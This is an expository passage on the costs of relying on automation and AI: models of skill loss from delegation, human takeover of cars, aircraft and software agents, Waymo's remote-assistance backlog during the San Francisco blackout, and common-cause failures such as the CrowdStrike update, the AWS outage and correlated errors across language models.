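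Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from a single figure in each of four fields: a decline of 17 per cent for pupils using GPT-4, 21 per cent for the Polish endoscopists, 30 per cent for people who navigate by satellite and 38 per cent for pilots. They calculated the speed for each field as β = −ln(1 − decline)/t, where t is the length of exposure. Because some value of β will match any decline, the match is not evidence for the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits leave no data to test it.

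The four figures also measure different things. The pupils' figure is a gap between two groups, so those with GPT-4 may have learned less without forgetting anything. The pilots' figure is the share who failed a task, so 38 per cent could fail after a small average loss of skill if many dropped just below the pass mark. The navigation figure comes from a correlation between satnav use and declining spatial memory, and a correlation does not measure how much memory people lost. The speed of forgetting would also have been far lower if it had been based on experienced endoscopists in Norway instead of the Polish figure. Their relative fall was only about 4 per cent, which could easily be chance.

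Park and colleagues also fitted their model to 102 national average mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used each country's internet adoption as its rate of delegation, and the model accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in scores. Internet access is a poor stand-in for delegation because people also use the internet to practise, play and talk to friends. Curricula and populations also changed over those years, and the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues accept that such data cannot establish a cause.

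Much of the close fit may also come from lasting differences between countries. The model has only three parameters, which all 15 countries share, so it presumably starts from each country's first score. If so, even a model that predicted no change might fit fairly well.

### What should be visible by now

Park and colleagues calculate K by dividing an AI's benchmark score by that of human experts, capping the ratio at 1, and averaging the results across tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a less generous estimate of its bar exam result. GPT-4o reached 0.94 in May 2024. By this measure, the leading models passed the threshold years ago.

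The prediction that capability will collapse is very hard to refute because the length of a simulation step is undefined. If a step is a week, the unit used for colonoscopy, nearly all 200 steps had passed by December 2026, and people who work with AI should have lost most of their unaided skill by then. If a step is a month, the simulation runs until late 2039.

Medicine provides one check that does not depend on the length of a step. GPT-4 matched human experts on the medical licensing exam in 2023, which gives K = 1 for medicine. At K = 1, the equations have no stable state in which people keep their skill, and delegation can only rise. Yet doctors have not been handing over all their work. Exam results seem a poor guide to what people can or will delegate, and Park and colleagues treat their values of K as upper bounds.

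PISA provides a rough check on younger people's skills, because pupils take the test without a chatbot. In the 2025 round, 46 per cent of pupils in OECD countries said they used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*. The average mathematics score fell 9 points from 2022 to a record low of 463, but it had fallen 17 points in the previous four years, which included the pandemic. Science scores were broadly stable from 2022 to 2025, although chatbots can do science homework too.

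Qazinform's *PISA 2025* reports that pupils who did not use chatbots for schoolwork generally did better in science than those who did. Among pupils who used AI to learn, moderate users did slightly better than rare or heavy users. The results therefore don't show that chatbots are harmless, though the gap in science may arise because weaker pupils ask for more help. A 2 per cent fall in mathematics is compatible with a slow loss of skill, or with no loss caused by AI, but it is far smaller than the simulated collapse.

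Few employers test their staff's unaided skills. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing them regularly and dividing the change in unaided performance by the time between tests. Huang and Vishnoi suggest a more demanding test of their own model, in which researchers would record how much people delegate, measure their unaided skill on randomly chosen tasks, and estimate where the boundary lies. The model gains support if people who start on opposite sides of the boundary later move apart, but it is wrong, at least for that kind of work, if most of them settle into moderate use with moderate skill.

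### Colleagues, habits and cheap offers

People also learn from colleagues how much to delegate. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members occasionally compare results with another member and tend to copy whoever does better. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, between 0 and 1, and AI-assisted work has a fixed value, b.

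A population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1, because the AI beats expert work only above that value. Going back is harder because once everyone relies on AI, a person who gives it up has no skill and gets poor results. Others follow only if that person regains enough skill before returning to the AI, which in Lambiotte's main example requires b to be below 0.32. When b is between 0.32 and 1, a population of either experts or AI users stays as it is.

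Doubling the speed of relearning raises the lower limit from 0.32 to 0.49, so a population can return from dependence even when the AI is somewhat better. The speed of forgetting affects neither limit, but it determines how easily a mixed population becomes dependent. Studies that measure only how fast people lose a skill therefore miss the speed of relearning, which matters most for whether they can return.

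A temporary advantage from using AI can permanently change how much people rely on it. Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. All 20 simulated populations went back to working mostly without AI when the increase lasted 15 units of time, but all 20 stayed with AI when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. That figure is only an illustration, because Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, but a trial period long enough for people to lose their skills may be harder to reverse than its organisers expect.

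Groups with the same average skill and the same share of AI users can differ in how close they are to a tipping point. In one set of simulations, every population started with 70 per cent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Populations with many skilled non-users gave up AI, while populations in which AI users held most of the skill came to rely on it completely. Skill among non-users matters more because their colleagues can see how well they work without AI.

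*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) examines two forces that oppose the loop. The first is crowding. When many people use similar tools, their work becomes more alike and, where originality counts, less valuable. If this effect is strong enough, it outweighs the loss of skill, and the population settles into a mix of people who use AI and people who don't. Crowding probably matters for advertising or fiction but hardly for colonoscopy, since a polyp detector is just as useful to a patient if every other clinic has one.

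The second force is habit. If people keep to one way of working for a long time, those who work without AI stay skilled, so others still have reason to copy them. In one comparison, this narrowed the range of AI benefit in which both high and low adoption are stable from 0.33–0.92 to 0.79–0.96. But persistent habits can also divide people into experts and those who can barely work alone, so many members of a profession might become dependent even if the profession as a whole does not.

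### If AI teaches, practice has value or the skill becomes obsolete

People who study the AI's answers may learn from the tasks they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi add this to their model by letting delegation pull skill towards the AI's level. If the pull is as strong as forgetting, someone who delegates everything ends with half the AI's skill instead of none. If it is three times as strong, they end with three-quarters. They never catch up with the AI, so they still have a reason to delegate. The tutor chatbot in the Turkish school experiment avoided this problem because pupils still did the work themselves.

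People may also value practice for its own sake, or because they expect to need the skill later. In the model, this works like a penalty added to the AI's loss. An AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04, and adding a penalty of 0.21 makes it as attractive as an AI with a skill of 0.5. The person in the table who delegated 30 per cent would then return to full skill. Until then, they would hand in worse work than the AI could have produced, which may be difficult if their employer judges only the results.

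In both models, losing unaided skill counts as bad even if nobody needs that skill. Park and colleagues say calculators are harmless because their scope is narrow and there is little social pressure to use them. They also tested whether people could benefit from spending the time AI saves them on a second skill. Total capability rose modestly above its starting level, but both skills collapsed once the AI had mastered the second one too. This result assumes that people have only two skills to choose from. In practice, they may find new work that the AI does badly, though this is not guaranteed.

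Preserving a skill does not necessarily improve the work people do with AI. When Di Santi and Florida removed skill loss from their simulation, the person and the AI together still did no better than the better of the two alone. The pair did better only when the person's skill could contribute directly to the assisted result. If a person adds nothing to an AI's work, the value of maintaining their skill depends on how often the AI is wrong or unavailable and how well the person can then take over.

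## Taking over when the automation fails

Suppose a level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway towards roadworks that its software cannot handle. The car must detect that it has reached its limit and alert the driver. The driver, who may have been watching a film, must then understand the situation, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. A takeover can fail at any of these five steps. If the software does not detect the roadworks, for example, it gives no alert, and even a quick driver may respond too late.

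### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines that action as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. It excludes putting hands back on the wheel, which seems to be largely a reflex and takes about the same time across situations.

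An analysis of 520 results found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each result is the mean for a group of drivers under one set of conditions, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), so individual drivers vary more than this range suggests. In one study of non-urgent takeovers, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Most drivers are fairly quick and a few are very slow, so a car that allows only the average time gives some drivers far too little. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

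Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment, they took an average of 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds to take over, and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. A quick takeover may therefore mean the driver was rushing, and Liang and colleagues report that tight time limits tend to produce poor takeovers.

Researchers have recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. Many experiments allow 7 seconds, although drivers given that long have shown a poor grasp of the situation. The recommended time is on average about 6 seconds longer than the measured takeover time, so most of it remains after the driver's first action. Much earlier warnings don't necessarily help, because drivers may dismiss them as false alarms.

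Much of this evidence comes from simulators, but *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They used level 2 systems, which leave the driver to watch the traffic. The paper analyses 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was only staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off, so they often did not wait for it to detect that it had reached its limit.

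In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Taking over may not have made things worse, because drivers step in when a gap is already closing and brakes need time to work. But a car should still keep checking for a collision after it hands over control.

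### Air France 447

An airliner's crew should have more time to take over than a driver, because a plane at 35,000 feet is seldom near anything it could hit. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

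Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. One of them said at once that he had the controls, which was a very fast takeover by the measure used in driving research.

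He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept raising it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either.

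The copilot had acted before he understood the situation. The BEA suggests he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, because pilots had learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with an approaching stall. The cockpit display listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not the fault itself. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, which shows pilots which control movements to make, disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes indicated that they should raise the nose.

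The stall warning also became misleading. It was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which happened as the stall deepened. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

The original fault lasted about a minute at most. In its reduced mode, the aircraft needed almost no nose-up or nose-down input to stay level, although the pilot had to keep the wings level himself. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight path, so handing control back to the crew in this way doesn't usually end in disaster. But those crews had tended to dismiss the stall warning, and none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. BEA concluded that safety planners had been wrong to assume that a surprised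 crew would first steady the aircraft and then quickly find the right procedure.

Automation explains the sudden return of control to the pilots, the change of control mode and some of the confusing signals. It does not explain why the probes iced up, a problem Airbus and Air France already knew about. Air France had modified the first of its aircraft two days before the crash. Automation also does not explain why the captain went to rest without leaving specific instructions for the storm zone or formally naming a deputy, or why the copilots did not tell each other what they were trying to do.

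The copilots' lack of training is harder to classify. They had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there, so they had never acquired the skill rather than letting it fade. Air France could have taught it, but the copilots had little chance to learn it on the job because autopilots normally fly the cruise.

### Taking over from a software agent

How long a person has to take over from a software agent depends on what the agent is doing. If it has stopped to ask whether it may edit a file, it can usually wait overnight. If it has stopped after moving half of a shop's customer records to a new database, orders may already be misdirected, and whoever takes over has to find out which records it moved. If it is still running, it may delete a thousand files before its user has read the first line of its log.

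Understanding what has happened can take much longer with agents than in a car. For instance, the log of the five agents that worked on a single geography question would take about half an hour to read. The table's figures for agents are rough estimates based on that example.

| Takeover | Time people need | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car | 2.7 seconds on average to act, and over 20 for some drivers | 5 to 15 seconds in most recommendations |
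| Air France 447 | Acted within seconds, but never recognised the stall | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning |
| Agent that has stopped to ask | Half an hour to read a long log | Hours or days, if nothing else depends on the task |
| Agent that is still running | A moment to stop it, half an hour to understand it | Possibly less than a second |

An agent's user can often stop the agent and then work out what went wrong, which a pilot cannot do with an aircraft in the air.

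### The San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so its operator has to provide human help another way. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs people to help its cars remotely. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a car automatically contacts this team when its software is uncertain how to proceed. The remote worker advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it, and the car then normally proceeds. One worker can help many cars, as long as few need help at once.

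Remote workers also have to understand a scene without having seen what led up to it. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that US accident investigators identified a case in which a remote worker told a car to pass a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later told city supervisors that the cars had coped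 well early on but that the remote team became overloaded in the evening.

Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times during the outage, according to company data cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives a similar figure in its account of a city hearing, but as the number of stalled cars. That must be a mistake. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, so some cars evidently stopped more than once.

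People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine.

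Waymo was also slow to stop the whole service. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling journalists that its cars were serving the city. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine. The company paused the service at 6 p.m., but its chief executive did not text the mayor to confirm this until after 8.24 p.m.

Waymo was only one cause of the gridlock. The company mainly blames the loss of so many traffic lights, and the city's trains also had to cut service. But human drivers don't have to wait for a remote worker's help at a junction where the lights are out.

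### How many people a fleet needs

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car needs help once every two hours, people must handle 500 requests an hour. At one minute per request, that keeps about 8 people busy. If a blackout means each car needs help six times an hour, there are 6,000 requests an hour, which requires 100 people.

Suppose the company has 12 people on duty, more than enough for a normal day. The table shows what eventually happens if every car stops and waits until it gets an answer.

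| How often each car needs help | People needed | Cars standing still with 12 people on duty | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once every two hours | 8 | About 8 | About 1 minute |
| Once an hour | 17 | About 290 | 24 minutes |
| Six times an hour | 100 | About 890 | 74 minutes |

In the last row, each car drives for nine minutes after getting an answer before it needs help again. Twelve people can answer 12 cars a minute, so they can keep only 12 × 9 = 108 cars moving. The other 892 are standing still, and at 12 answers a minute each stop lasts about 74 minutes. In the middle row, demand exceeds the team's capacity by only about 40 per cent, yet nearly 300 cars are standing still.

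The calculation probably underestimates how many people the company needs. Requests may take longer to answer in a blackout, and if they take two minutes, the fleet needs 200 people. A car that has received its answer may also be unable to move because another robotaxi is in the way. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, saw this in pictures of the San Francisco jams. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that the remote team may have to free some cars before others, which is hard if its software treats each car separately.

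Waymo has about 70 remote workers in the United States and the Philippines, according to Blasting News. If all of them were on duty and each request took a minute, they could answer 4,200 an hour. Waymo's 800 Bay Area cars alone would exceed that if each sent six requests an hour. The real frequency and length of requests may be quite different, however.

A company could employ 100 people for its 1,000 cars, but on a normal day 92 of them would have nothing to do. It could also take cars off the road as soon as requests for help start to rise, since 12 people can handle about 120 cars that each need help six times an hour. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness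 during crises* (2026). Extra staff would not help if the mobile network failed too, because the cars could not reach them.

The same arithmetic applies to software agents that stop to ask for approval. A team that can easily supervise 1,000 agents on an ordinary day may fall hours behind if a change to a website they all use makes them all stop at once.

### Stopping or carrying on in a reduced mode

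When a single car's automation can't handle a situation, stopping is often the safest response, because a stationary car is much less likely to hurt anyone and other drivers can usually go round it. When several cars stop at the same junction, they may block it completely and harm people outside the cars, such as a patient in an ambulance. Designers will miss this harm if they test only one car at a time.

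Engineers distinguish between systems that stop when something fails and systems that keep working in a reduced mode, with fewer functions or lower performance. A lift can stop between floors and wait for a technician, but an aircraft has to keep flying. When the speed readings failed on Air France 447, an A330, the flight controls kept working, though without stall protection. The people in charge of a system in a reduced mode have to know what it no longer does for them, and the copilot on that flight may not have fully realised that his aircraft could now stall.

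Waymo's cars already had a reduced mode for dark signals, which was to treat them as four-way stops, but the confirmation requests made the cars stop and wait for a person. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution. If a car's cameras miss a working red light during a power cut, a person is now less likely to catch the mistake.

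Pulling over is a compromise between stopping and carrying on. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3. Level 4 implies that a car can make itself safe without help, and a car stopped in the middle of a junction has not done so.

Other stoppages followed in 2026. After the fireworks on 4 July, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco for so long that some ran out of battery power, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Roadside crews and tow trucks had to remove them. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. after a storm flooded streets. It had monitored the forecast and already reduced its fleet, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according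 to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo paused its entire San Francisco service indefinitely from 4 a.m., according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Keeping cars off the road avoids having to rescue them, but the company can do this only when it has warning, and a substation fire or an earthquake gives none. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should make companies prove they can handle an earthquake.

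### Whether removing the takeover is safer

Because people take over so badly, designers might do better not to ask them to. A human fallback is worth having only if it fails less often, or less badly, than the machine's own response, and a driver who has been watching a film and has seven seconds to respond is a poor fallback. To use invented figures, suppose such drivers crash in one takeover out of 100, while a car that pulls over by itself causes a crash in one stop out of 1,000. If the crashes are equally serious, replacing each takeover with a stop would prevent nine crashes out of ten.

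Crash records lend this argument some support. According to SlashGear, Waymo says its cars have fewer serious-injury crashes, and fewer crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, than average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. If so, a car can be safer than an ordinary driver without anyone ready to take the wheel. But a designer choosing between a driverless car and a level 3 car, whose driver takes over occasionally, needs to know which of those is safer. Waymo's comparison doesn't show this, because it is with people who do all the driving themselves.

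Crash rates also leave out some of the harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency services and coming dangerously close to pedestrians and cyclists. An ambulance delay isn't counted as a collision, but a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late may be worse off than many people who have been in a crash.

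Waymo also still needs people to take over sometimes, but the task has moved from a driver in the car to remote workers and, when they cannot help, to whoever is nearby. By March 2026, police officers and firefighters had moved stuck Waymo cars in at least six emergencies, according to Blasting News. In one, near a roadside fire in Redwood City, a highway patrol officer drove the car to a car park about half an hour after the call for help. San Francisco's head of emergency management told a hearing that emergency crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance, which she considered unsustainable. Waymo says it has trained more than 30,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but an officer moving a robotaxi cannot attend to the emergency at the same time.

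## How a shared component makes many systems fail together

Waymo's cars stalled together in the San Francisco blackout because they all ran the same software and encountered traffic lights that had gone dark. Common-cause failures like this matter to people who depend on computers because many fallbacks rely on somebody else's system still working. A clinic whose computers fail can send its patients to another clinic, but not if the same fault has stopped the computers at every clinic in the city.

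### The beta-factor model

In engineering, the beta factor (β) is the share of a component's failures that also affect every similar component. In *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, Lagos and Ávila (2026) gave 31 models of component failure the same beta factor for pairs of components to compare repair policies for networks.

Suppose each of ten hospitals loses its records system on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10²⁰. If a tenth of each hospital's failures come from a part that all ten share, that part fails on 0.1 per cent of days, and all ten hospitals lose their systems together about once every 2.7 years.

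| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Days a year with at least one hospital down | Days a year with all ten down | Hospital-days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | Practically none | 36.5 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.37 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 36.5 |

The last column is the same in every row, so a manager who looks only at their own hospital's downtime can't tell which row describes the hospital.

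A common cause also makes backups less useful. If a hospital's main system and its backup each fail on 1 per cent of days, and the failures are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared part (a β of 0.1), both are down on about one day in 925. A third system hardly helps, because the shared part still stops all three on one day in 1,000.

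*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that share a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build many products. In its numerical example, the agents' separate mistakes cause an average of 0.15 units of harm, and a shared fault adds one unit in 3 per cent of episodes. The overall average is only 0.18, but the shared fault occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5 per cent of episodes, so the average harm in those episodes is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding agents evens out their separate mistakes but can't bring this average below 0.75. In a simulation with up to 2,048 agents, it settled at 0.752.

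The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared fault stops every system, while real faults often spare some. β is also hard to estimate for a new technology that has had few large failures.

### How components come to be shared

Organisations often choose the same good product independently, so they end up sharing a component, usually without planning to. The component may be an add-on to the operating system, such as security software, or a cloud region, which is a group of data centres in one area that runs services for thousands of companies.

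A foundation model can be shared without its users knowing. In January 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, made a configuration error while updating a model and reversed the change. According to GitHub (2026), full recovery took longer because OpenAI, which supplied the GPT-4.1 model, was also having problems. A GitHub customer who kept a ChatGPT subscription as a backup might have found both services affected.

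A supplier can also change many separate copies of a product at once through an update channel. Two hospitals with computers in different buildings and on different networks may still receive the same faulty file within minutes.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that detects attacks on computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early during startup to catch malicious programs that also load early. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon files of detection rules, which let it recognise new attacks without a change to its code. One of these files crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how.

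In February, CrowdStrike had introduced a type of rule with 21 inputs, but the code that ran these rules supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never read it. CrowdStrike's tests didn't read it either, so they missed the error. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. Falcon tried to read that input and went past the end of its list. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, this crashed Windows.

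CrowdStrike did not release such rules in stages, so the fault reached customers before anyone could notice it on a few machines. Microsoft's certification programme had tested the Falcon software with the rule files current at the time, but CrowdStrike could send new rules without recertification. More than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of those machines and waited, about 80,000 would have crashed. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes.

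Each time an affected computer restarted, Falcon loaded the same file and crashed Windows again. A computer that keeps crashing may not stay on long enough to download a corrected file. Technicians had to start many machines in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Meanwhile, some airlines wrote out boarding passes and some doctors went back to paper records.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike had recovered to more than 97 per cent of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. These figures include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of action on 24 July may have been much higher than 3 per cent.

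Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but they did not cause this failure. Ordinary rules in an embedded component were enough.

### The Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a large failure on 19 and 20 October 2025, though nobody had sent out a faulty update. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the failure to a hidden flaw in the automation that maintains the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Other computers use these addresses to reach the database.

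One program plans which addresses to list. AWS runs three copies of another program, in separate groups of data centres, to put the plans into effect, so the work can continue if one copy fails. The failure on the night of 19 October came from two of these copies interacting. One was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the database's main entry, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote this with its old plan. The other copy then ran a routine clean-up that deleted the old plan, along with every address for the database in that region. After that, none of the three copies could install a new plan, so engineers had to repair the list by hand.

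The engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2.25 a.m. US Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. Yet the disruption lasted until 2.20 p.m., because other systems had fallen behind. The system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines it manages. It tried to re-register them, but there were so many that registrations expired before they were complete and had to rejoin the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system selectively.

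Automatic health checks then made things worse. They tested new servers before their network connections were ready, treated them as faulty and took working capacity out of service. At 9.36 a.m. engineers switched off this automatic response, which returned the healthy equipment to service.

The failure also reached customers who might have thought they were safe. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made the service check their identities through Northern Virginia. AWS's own support centre switched to another region as planned, but invalid account data then locked out legitimate customers. A backup in another region protects a customer only if no part of it relies on the failed region, and customers can't easily check this.

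Some precautions worked. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions could still use those copies. Afterwards, AWS switched off the database's address-management automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. AWS presumably had another way to maintain the addresses, in which case it had relied on the automation without depending on it.

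### When an AI provider goes down

An outage at OpenAI on 23 July 2026 followed a similar course to the one at AWS, and a protective system again caused some of the harm. It disrupted ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models for some users for nearly seven hours. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure supplier's maintenance system had extended routine work to more network devices than intended, which cut traffic to and from one region. OpenAI's engineers moved traffic elsewhere, and the supplier reversed the change. The supplier's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then started dropping legitimate requests in other regions, and engineers had to have them lifted.

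A backup provider would have helped that day, but one may not always be available. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the companies confirmed the disruptions, but Notebookcheck found no official outage notice for Gemini. It found only about 500 user complaints about Gemini, compared with a peak of more than 35,000 for ChatGPT.

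Outages on the same day may coincide by chance, especially when outages are frequent, so they don't prove a common cause. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that days of serious disruption on AI platforms, measured by user complaints, rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Users of a failed service might also overload its rivals by switching to them. Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that this had happened between Claude and ChatGPT.

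Researchers have used outages to measure what people do without AI. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 full ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent compared with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied eight major outages in 2023. Total volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6 per cent during those outages, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*.

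These falls show that some investors relied on ChatGPT, but most trading continued. Investors could also wait for the service to return, so the studies are weak evidence about longer outages. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study of Italian software developers that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work over a short period after the ban began. Less experienced developers did better. But programmers were not yet handing whole tasks to agents, and a similar ban in 2026 might have a very different effect.

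### Shared errors that raise no alarm

A foundation model can keep running while it gives everyone the same wrong answer, whereas users knew at once when CrowdStrike's update crashed their computers. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a language model that mistakes a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed. Several insurers that use the model could then misjudge their claims in the same way, and an update to the model could prompt them all to revise their reserves at the same time.

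Such a change can be too small for any one customer to notice. Suppose ten hospitals use the same agent to read referral letters. Each hospital receives 20 urgent referrals a week, and the agent wrongly marks an average of one as routine. An update then doubles the average to two. Even a hospital that rechecked every letter would have little reason to suspect the update, because the old error rate would produce two or more errors in about one week in four. Across all ten hospitals, the average rises from 10 errors a week to 20, a total the old rate would reach only about once in 300 weeks. Anyone who pooled the hospitals' records would soon notice the change, but the hospitals may not know that they share a model.

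Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, β will rise as models improve, although each model will fail less often.

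One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both as a precaution would have gained almost no extra protection. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means their errors rose and fell together perfectly.

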